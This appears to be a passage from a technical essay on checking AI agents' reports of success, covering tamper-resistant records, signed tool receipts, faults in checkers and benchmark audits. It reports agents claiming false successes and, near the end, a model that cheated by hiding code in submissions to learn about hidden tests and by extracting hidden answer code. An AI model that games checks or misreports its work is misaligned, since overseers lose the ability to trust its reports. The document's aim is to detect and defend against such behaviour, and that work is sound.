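Peregrine's case suggests five questions to ask about any check on an agent. At Peregrine, only the fourth had a good answer.

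| Question | At Peregrine | Safeguard for an agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | Wasendorf forged it | Read another party's record, or a log that the database writes itself | Storage, and work to interpret the log |
| Who chooses the query? | Peregrine supplied the address | Fix the query before the agent starts | Somebody has to specify each task in advance |
| Who holds the credentials? | Wasendorf controlled access to the account | Give the checker its own read-only credentials | Another account to manage and protect |
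| Who makes the comparison? | NFA and the auditor | Run the checker outside the agent's environment | A second system to build and maintain |
| Who can see or delay the check? | Wasendorf received a copy of the form, and later had to authorise the new channel | Let the checker set the time, and save the verdict before the agent sees it | Some tasks have to wait for a verdict |

A log helps only if the agent has its own account, so that its changes can be told apart from everyone else's. Reading another party's record avoids this problem but may be slow or require a fee for each request. The record also must not be a copy of the agent's report. For example, one agent marked a flight booking "confirmed" in Google Calendar. The calendar belonged to another company, but the agent had written the entry, so it only repeated the agent's claim. If a record reaches the checker through the agent, a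 signature can show whether somebody else wrote it.

Fixing the query in advance means fixing its identifier and expected values as well as its wording. For a routine refund, a developer can write one template that takes the order number and amount from the customer's approved request. Unusual tasks take more work because a person has to write a postcondition for each one. A change to the database may also break old queries, and a broken query should return "unknown" instead of "holds".

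Separate credentials protect the check only if the agent can't change them. An agent with administrator rights can usually alter other accounts, so the company should not give it those rights, even if a person then has to handle the occasional task that needs them. Giving the checker read-only access also limits the damage if somebody steals its credentials.

A checker on the agent's own machine shares the agent's files, settings and network, so if the agent damages the machine by accident, it may damage the checker too. Running the checker on a separate machine avoids this, but that machine needs its own access to the company's data, and people have to notice when it stops running. A missing verdict should count as "unknown" and be reported to a person.

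The last safeguard prevents an agent from using the result of a readback to correct its report. To allow corrections, the checker can save its first verdict where the agent can't edit it, and then show the agent the result. Both the original error and the correction then remain visible. Training an agent to score well on the check creates further difficulties.

Few tasks justify every safeguard. A wrong tag on a contact does little harm, so a read-only query from the same machine may be enough to check for it. A check on refunds or deleted data needs more safeguards, because a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

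### What independence is worth

A check is less reliable when the agent can influence it. As a baseline, suppose agents report 1,000 successes, 50 of them false, and a check they can't influence catches 95% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones. On average, it passes 2.5 false successes (50 × 0.05) and 931 true ones (950 × 0.98), so about 0.27% of the reported successes that pass are false.

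Now suppose that in 40% of the false successes, the agent has also left a record that misleads the check, such as an order marked "refunded". The check passes all 20 of these. It still catches 95% of the other 30 and passes the remaining 1.5. In total, 21.5 of the 952.5 actions that pass are false successes, or about 2.3%.

In general, let *q* be the share of claimed successes that are false, *m* the share of those that also mislead the check, *d* the share of the rest that it catches, and *r* the share of true successes that it wrongly rejects. The share of all claims that are false and still pass is

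F = q[m + (1 − m)(1 − d)],

and the share of passed actions that are false is

F / [F + (1 − q)(1 − r)].

| Check | False successes that pass | True successes that pass | Share of passed actions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One check, never misled | 2.5 | 931 | 0.27% |
| One check, misled by 40% of false successes | 21.5 | 931 | 2.3% |
| The same check, catching all the rest | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |
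| Two such checks reading the same record | 20.1 | 912 | 2.2% |
| Two checks, never misled, with independent errors | 0.1 | 912 | 0.01% |

Improving the check from 95% to 100% barely helps, because 20 false successes still pass due to the misleading record. Adding a second check that reads the same record also barely helps, and it wrongly rejects about 19 more true successes. With the misleading record, the 95% check catches only 57% of the false successes (28.5 of 50). A much cruder check that caught 60% of them, but used a record the agent couldn't write, would do slightly better.

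A developer can easily miss the problem in testing. If every failure in the tests leaves the order unmarked, the check will catch 95% of them, and the developer will expect the 0.27% result. The tests should include failures after which the agent still updates the order.

The 40% is an assumption, and the real figure will depend on the task and the record. A company can look for false successes by comparing a random sample of the actions that passed with a better source, such as the payment company's records. A sample of 200 should contain four or five false successes if the true share is 2.3%, and most likely none if it is 0.27%. Sampling takes less work than checking every action against the better source.

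### Shared errors in separately written programs

The last row of the table applies only if the two checks fail independently. They may not, even when the agent influences neither, because two people who write programs for the same task may make errors on the same cases.

Engineers tested this assumption in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. This can make a system extremely reliable if the programs rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that 27 separately written programs failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

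Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities wrote the programs independently. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, chosen to resemble real use. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 700 of the million inputs.

For a group of three such programs, majority voting fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. If failures are independent and each program fails with probability *p*, this happens with probability of about

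3p² = 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015,

or 1.5 per million inputs. In Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average for groups of three is 0.00004, or 40 per million. Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but the independent model predicts a factor of more than 450.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which two programs rarely contained the same fault. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because voting fails when programs give wrong answers on the same input, even if their faults differ. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different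 parts of the code. The common factor was the function each program was computing for that input.

A later NASA study also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs developed by a method much like the one Avizienis's group favoured. But the effect looks smaller. With an average failure rate of 0.006, a group of three would fail on about 0.0001 of inputs if failures were independent, and the reported rate was 0.0002. Shared errors are therefore common, but a count from one set of programs can't be applied to another.

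In a comparison of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that test designers may overlook the same difficult cases as the programmers.

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many programs written from one specification. A company might have a model write several checkers for its refund agent. If the description given to the model doesn't specify the currency unit, all the checkers may accept 80 pence in place of £80. Checkers written by one model may share more errors than those 27 students' programs did, though the 1986 experiment can't show how many more.

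It helps if a different person writes the postcondition, starting from the original request rather than the agent's code, and if the checks use different records. Two programs that read the order table will both accept a false "refunded" status, however different their code is. A program that reads the payment company's entry can catch the error, even if the same person wrote all three programs.

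## Receipts signed outside the agent

A checker without access to a payment company's records can't look up a refund there, so its evidence may come through the agent, which could misquote or invent it. A *receipt* here means a record of a tool call with a code that another program generates using a secret key, so the model can't produce the code. The checker has to trust whoever holds the key, but not whoever delivers the record. Two designs published in 2026 keep the key in different places.

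### Hashes, codes and signatures

A *hash* is a checksum designed to expose deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash doesn't show who wrote the data.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret key. The writer computes t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, and a checker with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results. HMAC is a common type built from a hash. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, because both jobs use the same key. A shop can use MACs to protect its own records, but not to convince an outsider who doubts the shop.

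A *digital signature* uses two keys. The payment company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The verifier has to get that public key from a reliable source. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a proposed receipt format, forbids verifiers from relying on a key enclosed in the receipt, because a forger could sign with their own private key and enclose the matching public key. Peregrine's auditors made the same kind of mistake when they relied on Peregrine for the bank's address.

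### A receipt from the software that runs the tools

A language model only writes a request for a tool call. The software around it, the *runtime*, carries the request out. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the runtime makes a receipt for every call. For a search of a user's email, the receipt might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
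| `id` | A unique identifier for the receipt |
| `tool_name` | `email_search` |
| `input_hash` | SHA-256 hash of the search request |
| `output_hash` | SHA-256 hash of the raw result |
| `result_count` | 3 |
| `facts` | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" |
| `timestamp_ms` and `duration_ms` | The time of the call, and 150 milliseconds |
| `signature` | An HMAC made with the runtime's secret key |

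Suppose the user asks for messages from Alice:

1. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three emails and stores the receipt.
2. It gives the model the raw result and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It also tells the model to label each claim in its answer by source, such as tool output or inference, and to cite a receipt.
3. The model writes "Alice sent you 3 emails", labels this as tool output and cites the receipt.
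4. A checking program finds the receipt, verifies the HMAC, and compares the claim with the count and the facts.
5. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded".

If the model had written "5 emails" or "no emails", the check would fail because neither matches the count. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the program checks only that there are emails from Alice. If the model cites a search that never took place, the program finds no receipt for it, and the model can't forge one without the key.

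Basu writes that the signature covers the result count, but the published formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the timestamp. In a system built to that formula, someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the result count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still be valid. Including every field in the HMAC would fix this.

A larger weakness would remain. The person or company that runs the runtime, the *operator*, holds the key and so can make a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

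### How many errors the receipts exposed

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Basu inserted an error into 1,200 of them, 200 for each of six error types, and left the other 600 correct. The strongest alternative to NabaOS was a classifier trained on features of the response.

| Inserted error | NabaOS caught | Classifier caught |
|---|---|---|
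| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

Overall, Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and added 12 milliseconds per response. The classifier caught 68%, with 10% false alarms.

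The overall rate of 91% doesn't match the table. Each type had the same number of cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The 94.2% is also odd, because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should fail every time, and Basu doesn't explain the misses.

These rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Several of the inserted errors contradict a specific field of the receipt, while a real model might paraphrase an email misleadingly but get every name and number right. Basu acknowledges both limits. The method also depends on the model including the labels. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 85% for open-weight models, and NabaOS treats a response without labels as ungrounded.

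### A small test with signed responses

The service that receives the call can hold the key instead. wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes a small test of this idea, which a developer ran in a day on their company's website, without a comparison group. The developer asked 78 agents to find a formatting tool on the site, use it and return the raw response. The site attached an HMAC, computed from the data and the time, to every successful response and offered a public page for checking them.

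The developer accepted a claim of success only if the code was valid, the time fell within that round of the test, and no other agent had submitted the same code. The last two checks matter because a code copied from an earlier run would still be valid. All 53 claims passed.

The receipts revealed less fabrication than the developer had expected, because most agents that failed admitted it. They were more useful for confirming successes that agents had reported badly. One agent's log listed a single request, which was impossible because the task needed at least two, but its code showed that the site had produced the response. In another round, five of eight agents reported that the site didn't have the tool, although the tool was running at an unusual address. The receipts couldn't reveal this error because the site signs only successful responses.

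### A receipt from the service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) develops the same idea into a protocol called Sello, meant for an *owner* who doesn't fully trust the operator running the agent. For example, a shop might own a refund agent that another firm runs on its own computers.

The shop first creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the shop can read. The agent carries an *authorization token*, a signed pass that services check before they act, and the token contains the shop's public key. If the operator swapped in its own key, the token's signature would no longer be valid.

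1. The agent sends the payment company a request for an £80 refund, with the token.
2. The company verifies the token, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key and signs the result with its own private key.
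5. It submits the signed receipt to a *transparency log*, a public list that accepts new entries but is built to reveal any change to old ones. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

To make changes detectable, the log hashes neighbouring entries together, then hashes those hashes together, and so on up a tree until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Independent witnesses sign each root, so the log's operator can't quietly replace it. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries.

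To check on the agent, the shop computes the token's hash, which appears unencrypted on each receipt, and retrieves every receipt with that hash from the log. For each receipt, the shop confirms that it names this log, checks the proof against the witnessed root, looks up the payment company's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. If any step fails, the shop rejects the receipt.

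### When a thief has the service's key

Suppose a thief copies the payment company's signing key on Monday and the company finds out at noon on Wednesday. The company switches to a new key and publishes a revocation time for the old one. Owners then reject any receipt signed with the old key that the log recorded at or after that time. Receipts logged earlier remain valid, so the shop doesn't lose years of evidence.

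The rule uses the log's timestamp because the thief can write any date in the receipt. A forged receipt dated last month still gets today's timestamp when it enters the log.

If the revocation time is Wednesday noon, forgeries logged between Monday and Wednesday would remain valid. Moving the revocation time back to Monday would exclude them, along with every genuine receipt from those two days. Owners may also use a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so some could accept new forgeries until Thursday.

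### Cost and adoption

In Figuera's measurements on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. A signed receipt is 467 bytes, and verifying 100,000 of them would take about 32 seconds. These times come from a simulated log inside the same program, so they exclude the delay of reaching a real one. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt to the log in the background, but a service that crashes in between may complete a refund without logging the receipt.

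Adoption is a much bigger obstacle than speed. For the shop to have receipts for all its agents' work, its payment company, email provider and CRM vendor would each have to issue them. Whoever issues the tokens would have to include the shop's key, and someone would have to run the registry. In May 2026 Figuera put adoption at zero and wrote that services had no reason to take part. Regulation or payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts might change that. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists a Sello package, but that shows only that developers can install it.

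x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests, offers a more limited kind of service receipt. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a server that enables this feature signs its price before payment and a receipt when it returns a 200 response afterwards.

### One refund under four faults

We can compare two kinds of receipt for the £80 refund under four faults. A *runtime receipt* comes from the software that runs the tools, as in NabaOS, and a *service receipt* comes from the payment company, as in Sello.

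| Fault | Runtime receipt | Service receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims a refund but never called the tool | Exposes it, because the runtime has no receipt for the call | Exposes it only if the company issues a receipt for every refund and the shop can find them all |
| The company refused the refund and the agent reported success | Exposes it, because the recorded facts show the refusal | Exposes it, because the status is "denied" |
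| The company accepted the request but never processed it | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |
| The operator invents a refund | Does not expose it, because the operator can make a valid receipt | Exposes a forged receipt, but an operator who offers none leaves only a gap |

A misreported amount is harder to catch than a refusal. If the company refunded £50 and the agent reported £80, a runtime receipt would reveal the discrepancy as long as the runtime extracts amounts from the company's replies. Sello's standard fields contain only hashes of the request and reply. The shop could compare the reply's hash with the hash of the reply it expected, but it couldn't work out from a mismatch how much the company had paid. The company can make the amount visible by adding it in an optional field.

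When the company accepts a refund but never processes it, neither receipt shows the failure, because both accurately record the company's earlier reply. Sello makes this worse because none of its three status values means "pending", so a company that queues refunds might sign "success" as soon as it accepts one. The shop needs to check the company's records later or get another receipt when the refund settles.

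A shop that runs its own agent and wants to catch the model's mistakes can use runtime receipts, which need nobody else's cooperation. These aren't enough for a shop that relies on another firm's agent, or for an auditor who doubts the shop, because both would have to trust the operator. Service receipts are better in those cases, provided the operator doesn't also control the service. An operator could still evade them by using a different token, because the shop wouldn't know to search for that token's hash.

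### When a missing receipt means something

If the shop finds no receipt for a refund that the agent claimed, the refund may not have happened, or it may have happened without leaving a receipt. Let q be the share of claimed refunds that are false, and c the chance that a real refund leaves a receipt the shop can find. If false claims never have a valid receipt, then

P(claim is false | no receipt) = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − c)].

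Suppose 5% of the agent's refund claims are false. If the payment company doesn't issue receipts, c is 0 and the probability that a claim without a receipt is false stays at 5%, so the shop learns nothing from a missing receipt. If half of real refunds leave a receipt, that probability rises to 9.5%. If 99% do, it rises to 84%.

Even when every service issues receipts, the shop may not find them all. Proof that a log contains a receipt doesn't prove that the log returned every match. It could return ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that owners download the whole log and search it themselves, or that services submit each receipt to several logs.

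Some formats link receipts in a chain by putting the hash of each receipt in the next one, so removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain. But Farley points out that removing receipts from the end leaves every remaining link valid, and the latest receipt is often the one an operator would most like to hide. Detecting this requires the issuer to sign a statement of the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, and to put that statement where it can't be changed later.

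It also helps if services issue receipts for failures. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) proposes recording refusals, errors and timeouts as well as completed actions. If a service signs a receipt for every request it receives, a missing receipt suggests that the request never arrived.

The shop can match its own list of approved refunds against the receipts one by one, but none of this helps it discover an action it had no reason to expect. To catch such actions, Figuera suggests that chosen services send regular receipts even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a missing receipt would stand out. Figuera hasn't built this, and the operator might be able to block those messages too.

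### "The service says so" and "it happened"

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed this exact text, not that the text is true. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues state in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 internet standard for transparency logs, that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", who may be lying or mistaken. The benefit is accountability, because if the payment company signs a receipt for a refund it never made, the shop has lasting evidence for a dispute, though the customer still hasn't received the money.

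Readers can also easily infer more from a receipt than its fields support. Farley's format includes receipts for access decisions, in which "allow" means only that a policy permitted the action, not that the action took place. x402's receipts contain only the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and, optionally, a transaction identifier, although its documentation describes them as proof of delivery. They omit the amount and the content, so a server could send an empty page and still sign a valid receipt.

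A receipt can also be out of date, because its signature stays valid even if the bank later returns the money. So when the checker can query the payment company directly, the company's current record is better evidence than a stored receipt. Receipts are more useful when the checker can't do this, or when the company might later change its records or deny what it told the agent.

### What the receipts reveal to others

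NabaOS keeps its receipts on the operator's system, but the `facts` field holds names and subject lines in readable form. The receipts therefore need the same protection as the mailbox.

Sello encrypts each receipt's contents because its log is public. The signing service and the token's hash remain visible, so anyone can count how often one agent uses a particular clinic or lender. Anyone who holds the token can also compute its hash and find all the receipts linked to it. Since the agent presents the token to each service it calls, a payment company could discover which other services the agent uses. Using a separate token for each service would prevent this, but the shop would have more tokens to track.

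The shop must also protect its private key as long as the log exists. If it loses the key, it can never read its old receipts. Anyone who steals the key can read all of them, and the shop can't remove the receipts from the log.

### Standards work in late 2026

The log standard by Birkholz and colleagues came from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. It uses software supply chains as its example, but the method also works for other kinds of signed statement. The group's page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed 39 related drafts in late November 2026. Fifteen had "agent" in their titles, including a notice that work on one had stopped. Anyone can submit a draft, and the working group had adopted none of the 39, so the number is a sign of interest, not agreement.

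The drafts also differ on who should sign. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. This stops the operator from rewriting a record after submitting it, but a record that was false when submitted would still have a valid signature and place in the log.

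## When the check is wrong or the agent is scored on it

Even when the agent can't alter the record, a checker can return the wrong verdict, because the postcondition or the program that tests it may contain mistakes. A *false rejection* fails work that the agent did properly, and a *false pass* accepts work that it didn't do. A false rejection makes an accurate report look like a false success, so an unreliable check makes the count of false successes unreliable too.

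### 160 browser runs without an honest failure

A developer working alone tested two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, as browser agents on four small web tasks, running each model 20 times on each task. The developer fixed a success condition for each task before the runs and never showed it to the agent. For the login task, the page had to show a "Logout" link where it had shown "Login". When the agent stopped, a program tested the page against the condition and compared the result with the agent's report.

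| Task | False successes: Mistral Small | False successes: gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Element count | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false successes, or 57% of runs, compared with about 10% of the airline and retail runs in tau2-bench. In five more runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, the agent ran out of steps before finishing. The developer concluded that the reports carried no information about whether the work had happened, which is true of these runs because every agent that finished claimed success.

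Of the 91 false successes, 77 come from the element count and dynamic controls tasks, where two unrelated models failed 77 of 80 runs. A wrong success condition would produce the same result. For example, if a page took a few seconds to update and the checking program read it immediately, nearly every run would fail no matter how well the agent had worked.

The evidence is mixed. Three of those 80 runs passed, so the conditions could be met, although a check that read the page too early might also pass occasionally. The developer's write-up gives the exact condition and the agents' steps only for the login task. It also doesn't mention the obvious test of doing the other tasks by hand to see whether the check passes them. The deletion check looks sounder, because one model usually passed it and the other usually didn't. Excluding the two doubtful tasks leaves 14 false successes in the remaining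 80 runs. The agents still admitted no failures, but 14 cases are weak evidence that they never do.

The one exception was a separate set of runs in which the developer ended the session halfway through the task by clearing the cookies and reloading the page. Mistral Small noticed that the login page had come back and honestly reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This shows that the program could record an honest failure when one occurred. It also suggests that agents admit obvious failures more readily than subtle ones, though the evidence covers only one model and one kind of fault.

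The best-supported false successes came from a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the login task. It logged in, noted that the Logout link proved it had succeeded, and clicked that link. It then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." The agent did this in 34 of 89 runs (38%), with rates from 10% to 60% across sessions. The check was almost certainly right, because its condition is simple and the steps show the agent logging itself out.

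Nobody else has repeated the experiment. Groq, which hosted the Llama model, has since withdrawn it. The model's weights are public, so somebody could run it elsewhere, though perhaps not with identical behaviour. The developer is therefore too pessimistic in considering the Llama result impossible to reproduce.

### Faults in the test program

The developer found five errors in the test program, and two of them show how easily a test can confirm what its author expects. Llama's failed logins all seemed to follow the same four-step pattern, ending in a click on Logout. A script meant to test this looked for the pattern only in failed runs, so it could only print 100%. The developer rewrote the script to label every run, so it could have found the pattern in successful runs too. The pattern still held in all 17 failures it covered.

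The other error affected runs with planted faults. The program put a description of the fault into the agent's prompt at the step where the agent would otherwise have failed. Three kinds of planted fault produced no false successes, and for a few hours the developer believed that all three prevented them. An agent that has just read about a fault can easily report it, so the 18 honest reports out of 20 count only if those runs were free of this leak. The write-up implies but doesn't state that they were.

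Two of the planted faults also had no effect on the agent, which read only visible text and positions. For one, the developer had renamed the page's internal labels, and for the other, the developer had covered the page with a pop-up. Anyone who plants a fault should first confirm that it has an effect.

The developer discovered two of the five errors only because the program had, for unrelated reasons, saved the number of steps and the element the agent clicked. The raw evidence behind each verdict is therefore worth saving, even when nobody has a use for it yet.

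### A simulator rebuilt three times

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how accurately agents report their progress during a task and at the end. They asked models to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, such as "ready" or "completed", and compared the tag with the state of the simulated system. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 named the right stage 99.4% of the time before acting and 87.3% after completion, but only 11.5% mid-task.

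GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage because it wrapped all its replies in JSON, a data format that the scoring program didn't accept. With the wrapper removed, the same replies scored 99.6% before acting, 100% mid-task and 48.1% after completion. The 0% is correct if another program needs the exact format, but if the score is meant to measure whether Astra knew which stage it was at, most of the rejections were wrong.

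An earlier scoring rule had the opposite fault. In 20 of the telecom tasks, the agent must transfer the customer to a human. The rule ignored this requirement and counted those tasks as complete from the first turn, so it would have marked an agent correct for claiming completion immediately. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule after an audit.

Wang and colleagues also built a simulator that judged whether live agents finished their tasks. They rebuilt it three times, after finding defects in its scheduling, in its check of a time field, and then in the replacement for that check. Two further audits looked for valid actions that the simulator had rejected, and both led to corrections. Many test programs probably have similar faults that nobody has looked for, so researchers who publish such a record aren't necessarily less careful than others.

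### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

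| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand particular details of the code | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The tests demand features missing from the description | 18.8% | The description covers one bug and the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

In both examples, an agent could fix the described bug correctly and still fail. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model kept failing. The audit found flaws in 82 of 138 problems, and those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 problems were not part of this audit.

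OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The two reviews differed most on tests that miss part of the requested feature and so accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%.

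False passes may be more common than either audit suggests. A test that accepts incomplete work lets agents pass, so it would rarely appear in a sample of problems that a model keeps failing. The SWE-bench Pro filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts. An audit for false passes should start with passing attempts and check whether each one solved the problem.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so that model failed only 19.7% of tasks. If 27.4% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have passed some because the tests were too lenient, and others by guessing an unstated requirement or recalling it from training. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that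 it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. The test could therefore pass a model that had seen the answer while rejecting another model's sound fix.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The copied solutions might well work, but passing the test with them doesn't show that the models could have written them.

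### How to test a check

To test a check, a developer runs it on cases whose correct verdicts are already known. These should include genuine successes and planted failures. Suppose a shop's check requires a settled refund of 80, meaning pounds, but the payment company records amounts in pence. The check would reject a genuine £80 refund because it is recorded as 8000.

| Test case | Correct verdict | Verdict of the faulty check |
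|---|---|---|
| One £80 refund, settled | Holds | Does not hold |
| No refund | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| Two £80 refunds, settled | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| One refund of 80 pence, settled | Does not hold | Holds |
| The payment system doesn't respond | Unknown | Unknown |

In use, this check would reject every correct £80 refund, so the agent would appear to be reporting false successes. Testing it on one genuine £80 refund would expose the mistake. If the developer tried only the second and third cases, the check would seem perfect, and so would a check that always returned "does not hold".

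The genuine successes should include different ways of doing the task, because a check that accepts one known good repair, like the one Fu and colleagues used for each of their server tasks, might still reject another. A second engineer fixing the bug from the description alone would probably have exposed the `get_annotation` problem.

The planted failures should include more than doing nothing. The developer can have a test agent act on the wrong order, do the task and then undo it, or mark the order "refunded" without moving any money. The developer can also use real failures from past work. Someone other than the author of the check should choose the cases, because the author may overlook the same failures in both the check and the test cases.

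Wang and colleagues tested their scoring program on large sets of replies that should fail, either because they were blank or because they had the wrong values. Every measure of success had to drop sharply, because a score that stayed high would reflect the scoring program instead of the model. This test finds false passes with little effort, but it can't reveal false rejections. A program that gave GPT-6 Astra 0% for correct answers in the wrong format would still pass it.

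The developer should then count the two kinds of error separately. Let r be the share of genuine successes that the check rejects, and e the share of failures that it passes. If the agent really succeeds in a share p of tasks, the pass rate will be

pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)e,

and therefore

p = (pass rate − e) / (1 − r − e).

Suppose the check rejects 4 of 40 genuine successes and passes 2 of 40 planted failures, so r is 10% and e is 5%. If the check passes 70% of the agent's tasks, the agent's true success rate is about 76% (0.65 / 0.85). When r and e add up to 1, the formula can't be used because the check passes good and bad work equally often.

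This correction is rough because 40 cases of each kind are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. By the same arithmetic as for health probes, a check that caught all 40 planted failures could still wrongly pass up to about 7% of such failures in the long run. If the planted failures don't resemble the agent's real ones, e will be wrong however many there are.

The developer has to repeat the test whenever the checked system changes. A payment company might rename its "succeeded" status to "complete", and the check would then reject every refund. Running one genuine success and one planted failure through the check each morning would catch many such changes. If the share of rejected tasks jumps, it makes sense to rerun the known cases before blaming the agent.

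Changes outside the check can also alter how often the agent fails. When the browser developer added three decoy links above the Logout link, Llama's failure rate fell from 38% to zero in 26 runs. The links moved Logout away from where the agent tended to click, but the agent was no better at recognising that it had finished. In one version of Wang and colleagues' simulator, a reminder to continue included permission to use default values for missing information. Agents completed 81.1% of tasks with this permission and 40.8% without it. A small change to a page or prompt may therefore make an old false-success rate inaccurate.

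### When the agent works towards the check

An agent can also look for errors in the check during a task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

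METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
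| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Even the lowest estimate relies on METR having detected the cheating, because an attempt it missed would have counted as an ordinary success. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

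Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents persistently trying to get a scorer to accept cheats.

Training on a check can make such behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that score well more likely. If the score comes from the check, training favours whatever passes, whether or not the agent did the task.

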